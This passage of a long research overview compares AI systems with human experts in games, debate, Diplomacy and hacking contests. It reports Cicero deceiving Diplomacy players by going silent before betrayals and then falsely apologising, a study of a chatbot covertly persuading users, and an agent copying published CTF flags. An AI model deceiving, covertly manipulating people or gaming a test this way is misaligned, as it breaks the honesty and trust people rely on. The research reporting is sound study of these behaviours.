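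OpenAI tried training the program with more heroes, up to 25. OpenAI (2019) reports that after several weeks it played the new ones at about the level of the top 5% of players, but was improving too slowly to reach professional level before the match. Unfamiliar line-ups had also caused trouble earlier. OpenAI (2018) reports that in an exhibition in August 2018, the program won two games against a strong human team but lost the third, after the audience deliberately gave it bad heroes.

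Speed probably mattered less in Dota 2 than in StarCraft, because each program controlled only one hero. OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, only slightly faster than the roughly 250 milliseconds people typically need to react to something they see. But it still had the advantage of receiving all the visible information at once.

OpenAI held its public games soon afterwards to look for weaknesses. The program played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams, and 29 of the teams won at least once. People often gave up early, and OpenAI counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins. Without them, the program's win rate falls only from 99.4% to 99.0%.

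Humans took 459 games to get their first win against OpenAI's Dota 2 bot. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman as saying that players worked together to catalogue every weakness but found no easy trick. One team beat the bot ten times in a row, accounting for nearly a quarter of its 42 losses. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that three other teams won three in a row. A method that works for a few skilled teams may still be too difficult for most people to copy.

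OpenAI's earlier program for one-on-one games had been easier to fool. At a 2017 event, people played more than 1,000 games against it and tried to win by any means. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes one method, in which a player repeatedly lured the computer-controlled soldiers off their usual path until dozens were chasing the player. This tactic had not come up in training, and the program responded poorly.

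OpenAI Five held up much better, but four days of human attempts to beat it are a far weaker test than the trained adversary that defeated KataGo. Nobody has trained an adversary against OpenAI Five.

### Half-second turns in Generals.io

Generals.io, a simpler war game played in a web browser, comes closer to separating strategy from speed. Players spread their armies across a grid and try to capture the enemy general, which starts hidden in fog. Each turn lasts half a second, and both players' moves take effect together. A player can move only one army by one square per turn, so a program can't act more than twice a second.

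People already come close to the limit of one move per turn. For *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) replayed 10,000 ranked games to check their simulator. The games contained 6.3 million moves over 3.9 million turns. Since both players can move on each turn, they used about 81% of their opportunities. A program that moved on every turn would make only about 23% more moves than the average player.

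Speed of thought still matters. The program by Straka and colleagues takes about 32 milliseconds to choose a move, so it can reconsider the whole board every turn, while a person may need half the turn just to notice a change. Lengthening the turns to ten seconds would show how much of the program's lead depends on speed. If it still beat the best players about as often, its lead would come mainly from judgement.

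The program learnt by playing only against its current self, without human games or a league. It started with the two generals close together so that even random moves would sometimes win. Training took seven days on four graphics processors and covered about 40 billion turns, or roughly 630 years of play at normal speed. OpenAI Five had needed about 45,000 years of practice for its much more complicated game.

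The program played its matches using a running average of its networks from roughly the last thousand rounds of training. Straka and colleagues think this helped it retain the ability to beat kinds of opponent it no longer met in self-play. Near the end of training, the average was still about 32 Elo points stronger than the latest network.

In spring 2026, the program spent two months on the public ladder and came first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped with that period. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu, the other top-rated human, by 32 to 18. These scores correspond to Elo leads of about 180 and 100 points, though the second lead could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 200.

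The fog and random maps add chance, which probably keeps these leads small. The program also lost 40 of 346 games (12%) to people rated below 80 on the site's scale, where the best humans reach about 109.

Mithraaaa also played 256 games against the program, which never changed, and evidently didn't find a weakness that could be exploited reliably. But ladder players may have had little reason to look for one. The training code and the simulator are public, so other researchers could test the program harder by training an adversary against it.

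### StarCraft since 2019

No program seems to have convincingly beaten the best StarCraft II professionals in the full game under human speed limits since AlphaStar. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still treats AlphaStar as the milestone. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a similar program that trained in a league for 57 days, but its developers tested it against only four invited players from the game's top two leagues. SCC, another 2020 program, needed about a tenth as much computation as earlier work and beat top professionals in a live event, but one event isn't enough to tell how it would do once the world's best players had studied it.

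Much of the gap seems to come from a lack of effort. DeepMind declared its StarCraft challenge complete in 2019, although AlphaStar was still improving. It ranked in the top 0.5% of players after 27 days of league training and in the top 0.15% after 44. Later work listed in the writer Gwern's *‘AlphaStar’ directory* often had other aims, such as learning only from recorded games or testing how well language models play.

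OpenAI also stopped well before its Dota program reached its limit. It retired OpenAI Five from competition soon after the match against OG, then trained a second version from scratch with about a fifth of the computation. The new version beat the old one in more than 98% of games. This shows that the original was far from perfect play, though it doesn't prove that the new version would have beaten people by a wider margin.

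StarCraft's difficulty is also part of the explanation. Practising it takes a lot of computing power. Each learning program in AlphaStar's league needed 16,000 games running at once, while the Generals.io simulator can run more than 40 million turns a second on one graphics processor. AlphaStar's trouble with late-game armies also suggests that its league had explored only part of the game. It isn't clear to what extent more training would have fixed this, and nobody has made a comparable effort with 2026 hardware and methods.

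### When speed is a fair advantage

The limits in these games controlled for different things:

| Program | Limit on its actions | Advantages that remained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, December 2018 | about 280 a minute on average, with faster bursts | accuracy, bursts, a view of the whole visible map | 10–0 against two professionals |
| AlphaStar, final version | 22 in five seconds, through a camera | accuracy, few wasted actions | 61 wins in 90 ladder games |
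| OpenAI Five | 7.5 a second for each hero | all visible information at once | 2–0 against the champions |
| Generals.io program | one per half-second turn, as for humans | speed of thought | 221–85 against the top two players |

Whether these advantages are fair depends on what the contest is meant to measure. If the aim is to predict who would win a real conflict, speed should count. When a network is under attack, an automated system that responds within a second may do better than a wiser person who needs an hour. Limiting the system's speed in the contest would understate how dangerous or useful it is.

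Speed makes it hard to tell whether a machine understands a game better than people do, or whether its lead would carry over to slower contests. AlphaStar's perfectly controlled attacks in 2018 are little guide to how it would plan a campaign in which both sides had weeks for each decision. The Generals.io result is more relevant, although players in that game still have only half a second per turn.

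Strategy and speed can't be separated completely, because the best plan depends on who has to carry it out. An attack on three fronts may be excellent for a program that can control all three but foolish for a person who can watch only one. With a speed limit, the program needs plans that would also work at human speed. If it still wins, people can learn from its strategy, but they have little use for a plan that depends on inhuman control.

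## Does the lead survive negotiation and alliances? Diplomacy and debate

The programs that beat champions at Stratego and Generals.io faced one opponent at a time, and that opponent could win only by outplaying them. In Diplomacy, a player can also win by getting other players to help.

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each. Players negotiate in private, but their promises aren't binding, and they all reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move, or support another unit, including another player's. All units are equally strong, so a lone attacker can't dislodge a lone defender, but an attacker with one supporter can. The first player to hold 18 centres wins. If the game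 ends earlier, a common scoring system squares each player's number of centres and divides by the sum of all the squares. A player with 10 centres, when the others have 8, 6, 4, 3, 3 and 0, scores 100/234, or 43%. The average score is always one seventh, or 14.3%.

### Coalitions and conventions

Skill doesn't make a unit stronger in Diplomacy, so even a brilliant player with ten units will struggle against neighbours who together have fifteen and support one another. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, note that experienced players often draw because they unite to stop anyone from reaching 18 centres. Looking dangerous is therefore a disadvantage, and with seven players no equilibrium strategy guarantees protection against a coalition.

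Moves also have to fit what other players expect. If Austria orders an army to support an Italian attack, the order is wasted unless Italy attacks that turn. People rely on shared conventions about which openings and alliances are normal, and a program that learns only by playing copies of itself may settle on conventions that no human uses. Language is the extreme case, since copies that invented their own signals would have no reason to develop English.

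Meta's researchers used only self-play to train DORA, a program that plays Diplomacy without messages. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* reports that DORA was superhuman in the two-player variant, France against Austria. In the seven-player game, its results depended on which programs it played against. Programs trained on human games did extremely badly when one of them faced six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also did badly against six of those programs.

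DORA's successor, Diplodocus, also used self-play, but with a penalty for straying from human habits. Instead of its expected score u, it maximised

U = u − λ × D(π, τ)

Here π is the program's mixture of possible orders, τ is the mixture that a network trained to imitate people would choose, D measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets how heavily the program penalises that departure. Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10% of the time, but the expected score is 0.20 for A and 0.25 for B. With λ at 0.1, the program chooses B about 15% of the time. With λ at 0.01, it chooses B 94% of the time. Diplodocus planned as if players had a range of values of λ, then used a very small value to choose its own orders. It therefore predicted fairly human play from others but could depart further from human play itself when other orders had higher expected scores.

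Both programs played in a 200-game tournament without messages, with one program and six people in each game. The people knew a program was playing but not which power it controlled. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, two versions of Diplodocus came first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA came 32nd with 13%, slightly below average. The highest-ranked human averaged 25% over 13 games, and the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. But it clearly did better than DORA, which suggests that tactical skill helps a program much less if it has no model of how people play.

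Diplodocus played unconventionally even though it had learned human habits. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero. He saw Diplodocus build fleets as Germany, which people usually play with armies. As England, it once abandoned its entire homeland, later recaptured territory there and finished in a very strong position. In another game, it gave his units support they didn't need, apparently to show goodwill, and attacked once he had relaxed his defences. Zijlstra adopted some of its ideas and says this helped him match its results for a long time in one tournament.

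An older Meta program, SearchBot, faced people who were looking for its weaknesses. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) reports that the top two finishers at the 2017 world championship played 35 games in total, each as the only human against six copies of SearchBot. They averaged 5.7%, compared with 39.1% against six copies of an earlier program. This is good evidence that SearchBot had no easily exploited weakness, but a lone human had no other people to form a coalition with. As in Go, a machine was more effective than people at exploiting weaknesses. A program trained to exploit a faster, weaker imitation of SearchBot scored at least 42% against six copies of it.

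### How Cicero joined a planner to a language model

Meta's Cicero, announced in November 2022, played the full game, including the messages between players. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes two main parts. A planner uses the board and the conversations so far to predict what each player will do, and chooses Cicero's orders. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, very small by current standards, then turns the plan into messages.

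Cicero's language model learnt from about 40,000 human games containing 12.9 million messages. Another model had labelled each message with the orders it implied for the sender and the recipient, so the language model learnt what people write when they have particular orders in mind. During a game, the planner supplies the orders. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with a neighbour's help, for example, the message may ask for support there in return for a favour. Filters then remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or reveal too much to an enemy. The planner recalculates every time Cicero sends or receives a message.

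Cicero adjusts its plan to what other players say. In one example, it plays France and offers England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero puts the chance of an English withdrawal at 85% and pulls back its own fleet. If England replies angrily, Cicero puts the chance of an English attack at about 90% and attacks first. If England accepts but also asks France to vacate two provinces, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies where they are.

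Meta anchored both parts of Cicero to human play for the same reason that Diplodocus needed it. Cicero's partners had to understand its messages and find its proposals normal enough to accept. Cicero was mostly honest because its messages described the orders it intended at the time, but it could change those orders later.

Cicero played 40 games in an online Diplomacy league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once, and second of the 19 who played at least five games. Its opponents didn't know that one player was a machine, so they had no reason to unite against it for being one.

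### Two dozen games that separated talk from tactics

These results don't show whether Cicero won through diplomacy or through tactics. To find out, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues organised 24 more games, with over 200 player-hours of human play (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024). Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats. Across all the games, people held 69 seats and Cicero held 99.

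To recognise persuasion, the researchers had people enter their intended orders before each round of negotiation and recorded Cicero's plans from its planner. If Germany intended to enter the North Sea but moved to Sweden after England suggested it, this counted as successful persuasion by England. If Germany promised to move to Sweden and went elsewhere, it counted as a broken commitment. Players also marked which of their own messages were lies and which messages they received seemed to be lies.

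The games produced 27,665 messages, so the researchers needed a program to find suggestions and promises. Annotators translated 8,878 passages from earlier human games into abstract meaning representation, a notation that reduces a sentence to who does what to whom. The researchers trained the program on these translations and checked its results on about 4,800 messages. It found 72% of the cases of persuasion, and 81% of the cases it flagged were real. It found 71% of the broken commitments, but only 51% of those it flagged were real.

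Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, although people were about twice as good at persuading each other as Cicero was at persuading them.

| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, with three of the seven copies able to send messages. Some sent ordinary messages, some could send only information about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. Compared with random messages, the best form of communication added 0.2 supply centres, which is indistinguishable from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. They conclude that Cicero relies on strategy and has not mastered communication.

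### Did tactics make up for weak diplomacy?

Cicero won 20 of 24 games, partly because it held 59% of the seats. If every seat had the same chance, it would have won about 14 games, and 20 or more only about 1% of the time, so its advantage is probably real. Each copy of Cicero won about 20% of its games, while each person won at most 6%. The advantage also varied by country. As Turkey, Cicero averaged 6.9 centres and people averaged 1.1, but as Italy the averages were 4.1 and 3.9.

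The strength of the human players is hard to judge. The researchers recruited them from Diplomacy forums and paid at least $70 per game. They write that Cicero also beat top players, but give no ratings. The pace also favoured Cicero, because a person with six opponents and ten minutes per turn had less than two minutes for each conversation. Each copy of Cicero sent about 205 messages per game, compared with 107 for each person, and the researchers suspect that inexperienced players felt overwhelmed.

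The players knew that some of their opponents were machines, but not which ones. By the end of a game, their guesses reached an average F-score of 0.81, where 1 means no mistakes. This was close to the score of about 0.8 that a player would have gotten by calling all six opponents machines. Still, people marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as lies and only 2% of their messages to each other, so they evidently had some idea which opponents were machines.

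In the 2022 league, people outnumbered Cicero but didn't know a machine was playing. Players in 2024 knew, but Cicero held most of the seats in most games, so even players who had identified every machine could not easily have ganged up on them. A harder test would put one openly identified Cicero at a table with six experts who had studied it.

The evidence that Cicero was weak at deception is also less clear than the evidence on persuasion. Meta designed it to be mostly honest, and about half of the broken commitments the program flagged were errors. The count also misses deception by silence. Zijlstra describes how Cicero stopped writing to players it was about to betray, because its filters rejected every honest message as harmful to its plan. Afterwards it often apologised for not seeing the player's message in time. According to Zijlstra, this worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero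 didn't try it repeatedly on the same player.

Cicero partly made up for its weakness at persuasion by sending more messages. About 8% of messages from both Cicero and humans were attempts to change someone's orders. Multiplying this share by the success rates and the number of messages suggests that each copy of Cicero changed a given person's orders roughly 0.22 times per game, compared with roughly 0.27 for another human. That gap is much smaller than the gap per message.

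Superior tactics therefore made up for weaker persuasion, at least at a fast pace and against players of uncertain strength, but DORA's results show that they could not make up for ignorance of human conventions. Cicero needed broad enough skills to be a credible ally. We can't tell from its games against people how it would have done without language. The 180 games between copies of Cicero don't resolve this either, because the copies already share the same habits and have less need to talk.

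### General-purpose models at the table

Cicero had a planner built for Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) instead tested language models with no special training on the full game. The models read a text description of the board and a list of legal orders, and negotiated with each other. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better, but 6% to 14% of orders were invalid.

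Small models playing Diplomacy tended to leave their units where they were. Forcefully telling them to attack raised Devstral-Small's record as France from 3 wins in 10 games to 9 in 10. A model's score may therefore understate how well it could play with better instructions.

The two highest-scoring models, OpenAI's o3 and Kimi-K2, also played without messages. In those games, o3 led by 3.1 points on the researchers' scale, compared with only 0.65 when the models could negotiate. Duffy and colleagues suggest that friendly relations may have made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, negotiation can shrink a stronger player's lead, although with so few games the difference could easily be due to chance.

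Two later studies looked more closely at how models negotiate. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) analysed 4,000 games between people and found that discussing concrete moves, building rapport and offering reassurance best predicted success. Language models used a different mix of tactics until the researchers trained them on human messages, but the study didn't test whether the training helped them win. In *Age of LLM* (2026), 15 models played 54 matches of a two-player war game with hidden information. They made many diplomatic offers but almost never trusted each other, and accepted a peace agreement only once.

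None of these three studies had models play against people, so they provide little evidence about whether AI has a lead over humans. The models of late 2026 are also far more capable than those Duffy and colleagues tested. Combining one of these newer models with a planner like Cicero's might well remove much of Cicero's weakness in conversation.

### AI against champion debaters

The best evidence that newer models can persuade people comes from outside Diplomacy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI, without being told which, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers measured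 persuasion by comparing the change in these ratings with the change among participants who had chatted about something unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
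| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their average effect then rose by about one point, which could be chance. No human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

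Much of the AI's lead came from the speed and length of its replies. They averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, the AI tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so the AI's advantage doesn't depend on being right more often.

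The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for Save the Children competed with an AI to collect donations for the charity. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

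These results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion, at least in text conversations without a speed limit. The tie at human speed fits their view better, since it suggests the AI's short messages were little more persuasive than those of well-prepared experts. Their specific prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interest, and giving a few pence to a respected charity is a weak test of that.

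The experiments also had no opponents who could respond creatively, since the AI and the debaters spoke to different people and nobody argued the other side. In an election, voters hear from rival campaigns that can answer each other and use AI themselves. A Diplomacy player has more reason to be suspicious than a survey participant, and can see on the next turn whether an ally kept a promise.

### When the listener hasn't agreed to listen

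Persuasion also requires people's attention. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for everyday use and recruited 3,160 American voters, who first used it normally for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

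Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. When the researchers treated one question as a yes-or-no vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, covert persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The 1-point shift could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

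The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to encourage it. Among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The relevant passages had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so pushing harder might have driven people away.

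The experiment had no human persuader, so it doesn't measure AI's lead over people. A person trying to slip basic income into chats about recipes and holidays would probably do badly too. The experiment does show that a large advantage within a conversation may matter little when that conversation rarely happens.

Open human contests don't favour people just because they involve talking. AI beat champion debaters at persuasion in text, and Cicero outscored most of its human opponents despite being a worse persuader. People are better protected by their ability to ignore a persuader, check its claims against other sources, and join forces against a player who is getting too strong. The Diplomacy games and the debating experiments gave them little chance to do these things.

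## How does AI rank against human teams in hacking competitions?

For most tasks in a capture-the-flag (CTF) competition, the organisers hide a short piece of text, called a flag, behind a security weakness in a program, website or encrypted file, and a team scores points by finding the flag. This is a simpler test than in Diplomacy or debate, where a machine succeeds only if people respond to it in the right way.

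### Three kinds of contest

Most CTFs are puzzle boards, also called Jeopardy-style contests. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rules: every team gets the same challenges, harder ones earn more points, and speed often breaks ties. The difficulty ranges from picoCTF, for school pupils, to the expert contest at DEF CON, a yearly hacking conference in Las Vegas.

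In an attack-and-defence contest, each team runs its own copy of the same flawed software and must repair it while breaking into the other teams' copies. In 2016, the US defence research agency DARPA held such a contest for machines only, in which seven automated systems competed for nearly ten hours. Shapira (2026), in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, explains that a system could lose points if its repair stopped the software from working, so no system could win by switching everything off.

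In network-defence contests, students run an imaginary company's computer network while professional hackers recruited by the organisers attack it. Instead of finding flags, the students have to keep the company's services working while dealing with requests from its managers.

All three formats are more open than a board game because people invent new tasks for each event. Tang and colleagues point out that the exact solution to one CTF challenge rarely works in a later contest, so an AI can't practise the same game millions of times as AlphaZero did. But a computer can check a flag instantly, so an AI that tries a hundred ideas gets immediate feedback on each one, which is far better feedback than a chief executive gets.

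KataGo was the target of an attack, but on a puzzle board the AI is the attacker. Even an inventive puzzle author makes every choice before the contest starts, so the AI can search for a weakness in something that doesn't change, just as the adversary did with a frozen copy of KataGo. In network defence, people search for the AI's weaknesses and can change their plans when an attack fails.

Unfamiliar tasks seem to be harder for AI. In CTFusion, a study Shapira describes, AI systems solved an average of 14.4% of the challenges in an older public collection but only 6.3% of those in five live contests. The live challenges may have been harder. However, when the researchers let one system search the web while it worked on the old challenges, they found 63 cases of it copying a published flag. Live contests are therefore a better guide to AI's ability than old challenges.

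### Where AI stood in 2025

In March 2025, Palisade Research ran AI tracks at two contests with Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking competitions. The AI entrants were "agents", language models with software that lets them run commands and use tools. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, report that the first contest had 20 challenges, which the organisers had chosen so that an AI would solve about half. Four of the seven agents solved 19. The best agent, CAI, came 20th out of 403 registered teams.

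CAI ranked in the top 5% of all teams, but only 158 teams solved anything, and it ranked in the top 13% of those. The best human teams were also about as fast as the agents. Some members of these human teams had years of experience on internationally ranked teams and already knew the standard techniques.

The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, took place a week later, with 8,129 human teams and a more varied set of 62 challenges. CAI solved 20 and came 859th. Palisade's entry, which used Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, had solved 19 of 20 challenges in the first contest but solved only 5 in this one. About two-thirds of the new challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, and Palisade hadn't designed its software for that. The poor result is therefore weak evidence about the model itself, but it shows that an AI's skill can go unused when its software supports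 too narrow a range of tasks.

Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests between February and June 2025. It doesn't say which versions competed, but newer models have since replaced all of them.

| Contest | Date in 2025 | Format | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western US college defence contest, qualifier | 8 February | network defence | 10th of 28 |
| picoCTF | 7–17 March | puzzles for school pupils | 297th of 10,460, with 32 of 41 solved |
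| AI vs Human, the first Palisade contest | 14–16 March | puzzles | 30th of 161, with 19 of 20 solved |
| Western US college defence contest, final | 28 March | network defence | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF | 4 April | expert puzzles | none solved |
| DEF CON qualifier | 12–14 April | expert puzzles | none solved |
| Airbnb's contest for technology companies | 24–26 June | puzzles | 39th of about 180, with 15 of 30 solved |

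Claude did well against school pupils and badly in expert contests. It solved nothing at PlaidCTF, though neither did about 70% of the teams. At Airbnb's contest, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and rose to fourth place. It solved only two more in the next two days, while human teams kept solving challenges and overtook it. People gained more from extra time than Claude did, as in handicap chess.

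In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), CAI's developers draw a much bolder conclusion from that year's contests. They describe puzzle boards as a solved game for well-designed agents and say that attack-and-defence contests test abilities that are still uniquely human "for now". They cite five contests as support, including Cyber Apocalypse, although CAI came 859th there. CAI did better in later contests. It reached 10,000 points 37% faster than elite human teams in a contest on industrial systems, and in November it won $50,000 at NeuroGrid, another Hack The Box event.

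### The typical team and the best team

NeuroGrid allows a more direct comparison, because teams with and without AI attempted the same 36 challenges. According to Shapira, 120 teams used AI and 958 did not. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others, but that the ratio was only 1.69 among the top 5% of teams. The best AI teams were three to four times as fast, but the only team to solve all 36 challenges was human, and the best AI team solved 32.

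Even most teams in the top 5% were far from elite. Of the 36 challenges, those with AI solved 27% (about ten) and those without it solved 16% (about six). The human team that solved all 36 solved far more than the rest of its group. AI's advantage was therefore largest over ordinary teams, smaller over good ones, and absent against the very best.

The human victory at the top is weaker evidence than it seems, because human-only teams outnumbered the others by eight to one. If AI made no difference, the best team would be a human-only one 89% of the time (958/1,078). The fall in the ratio from 3.2 to 1.69 also doesn't necessarily mean that the gap in percentage points shrank. The gap between 27% and 16% is 11 percentage points, and the gap between average teams was smaller than that if the average human-only team solved fewer than 5% of the challenges.

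Teams also chose whether to use AI, so some of the difference may come from which teams chose to use it. In Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered an AI agent, compared with 33 of the top 100. Pogorelec notes that the strongest teams had adopted AI first, which doesn't prove that AI made them strong.

AI agents held 2.7% of the accounts in that contest and submitted 4.2% of the flags. AI may also have found some of the other flags, since anyone can submit a flag that a chatbot has found. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from three the year before. The organisers had changed the challenges, so the increase can't be credited to AI alone. But by 2026, a high place for a "human" team was no longer good evidence of what people can do without AI.

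### Agents on their own

Some agents have also beaten human teams without a person directing them. On 15 November 2025, an autonomous system built on a general-purpose model won a student contest at Florida State University. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) reports that it scored 215 points, while the two best human teams scored 205 and 200 and no other team reached 135. Only 22 teams solved any challenges, and most entrants were students who had taken the university's hacking course. The system's developers accept that one narrow win doesn't show it is better than human experts.

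Tang and colleagues tested agents at another university contest, a 24-hour event with 17 new challenges. They ran four agent programs, each with three different Claude models, on the same challenges as the students. The best of the 12 combinations cost $96 to run and scored 4,900 out of 7,700 points, which would have earned second place. Picking the best of 12 after the event overstates the AI's performance. Many of the students were also inexperienced, since 17 of the 41 who took part in the study had never entered a CTF.

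Those students had an AI assistant, yet most teams did worse than the best agent alone. Many gave the assistant vague instructions or left out information it needed, and some kept repeating a question, hoping for a better answer. The agents wrote their own instructions and avoided these problems. This counts against Barak and Edelman's expectation that people with AI tools will keep up with AI working alone, at least when the people are beginners.

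Human experts seem to add more when they work with AI. An AI entrant competed in the final of Codegate, an international hacking contest in Seoul, for the first time on 23–24 July 2026. It came 18th in the general division (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*), after a qualifying round that drew 3,333 people from 88 countries. The teams that beat it also used AI, and skill at combining several AI models helped decide who won. The value of a human partner therefore seems to depend on the person's ability, as Ming found in the prediction-market pilot.

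An agent built by Veria Labs had done much better at BSidesSF 2026, a contest linked to a San Francisco security conference. It ran several models on each challenge at once and had them share what they found. The agent solved all 52 challenges and came first out of 688 teams. However, Shapira points out that 15 other teams also got the maximum score, so only the tie-break separated them. The contest was too easy to show which of the best teams was strongest.

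DEF CON's main final is a harder test, because it is an attack-and-defence contest between expert teams. Carnegie Mellon University reports that MMM, a team that includes its students, won in 2025. At the August 2026 conference, a team from the security company AUTOCRYPT won a side contest in car hacking. ThreatCluster's *AUTOCRYPT Secures First Place at DEF CON 34 Automotive Hacking Competition* (2026) reports that the team used several AI agents, beat a field of 83 teams and finished every challenge in 25 of the contest's 50 hours. This result doesn't show how an autonomous agent would do in the main final, because people were in charge of the agents and the side contest had different competitors and tasks.

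### What agents still miss

Agents and people find some of the same tasks hard, but not always. In the first Palisade contest, the one challenge that every agent failed was also the hardest for people, and only about 14% of human teams solved it. But Tang and colleagues found that some challenges were hard for students and easy for agents, and others the reverse. Agents had more trouble with tasks that required a lot of interaction with another system.

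In another 2026 study that Shapira describes, the best agents solved 19 of 30 new website challenges. More elaborate designs made the agents cheaper and more consistent but didn't raise that total. One agent's planner recognised the weakness in 23 of the challenges, and the agent exploited it in all but four of those, so noticing the weakness was harder than exploiting it. Agents did especially badly when they had to work out what a website was supposed to do before they could see what was wrong with it.

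This looks like a lack of breadth, since the agents handled the kinds of weakness they recognised well and were nearly helpless with others. On a puzzle board, an agent with such a gap loses only the points for the affected challenges, but a live attacker who finds a gap in an AI's defence can keep exploiting it.

### When people attack the AI

Claude came 10th of 28 and 6th of 9 in the two defence contests it entered in 2025, and both results may overstate its ability. In the first, the attackers were less aggressive towards Claude than towards the students. In the second, Claude didn't have to protect physical devices such as security cameras, because Anthropic couldn't reproduce that part of the set-up.

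Claude also had problems unrelated to inventive opponents. One server displayed an animated aquarium to anyone who logged in. The fish pictures filled Claude's working memory, and after summarising them it lost track of its attempt to log in. In the qualifier, it eventually started writing about philosophy instead of defending the network. These failures make it hard to tell how much of its low rank was due to the attackers and how much to the length of the contest.

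In March 2026, two Anthropic research fellows entered a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents in the Western regional final. qweary, one of the attackers, writes in *When the Swarm Met the Swarm* (2026) that this time the AI had the same network and management requests as the students.

The national final followed on 24–25 April, with ten student teams and an AI team from Anthropic. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that the AI team had up to 32 agents and little help from Anthropic's staff, while each student team had eight members. The AI came seventh out of 11, and Dakota State University won.

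Two human attackers directing their own AI agents took on the AI team, while other members of the attacking group took on the students. The ranking therefore depends partly on how good the attackers each team faced were. The AI also faced stronger creative opposition than a human chess player provides, because its attackers were inventive and had good tools.

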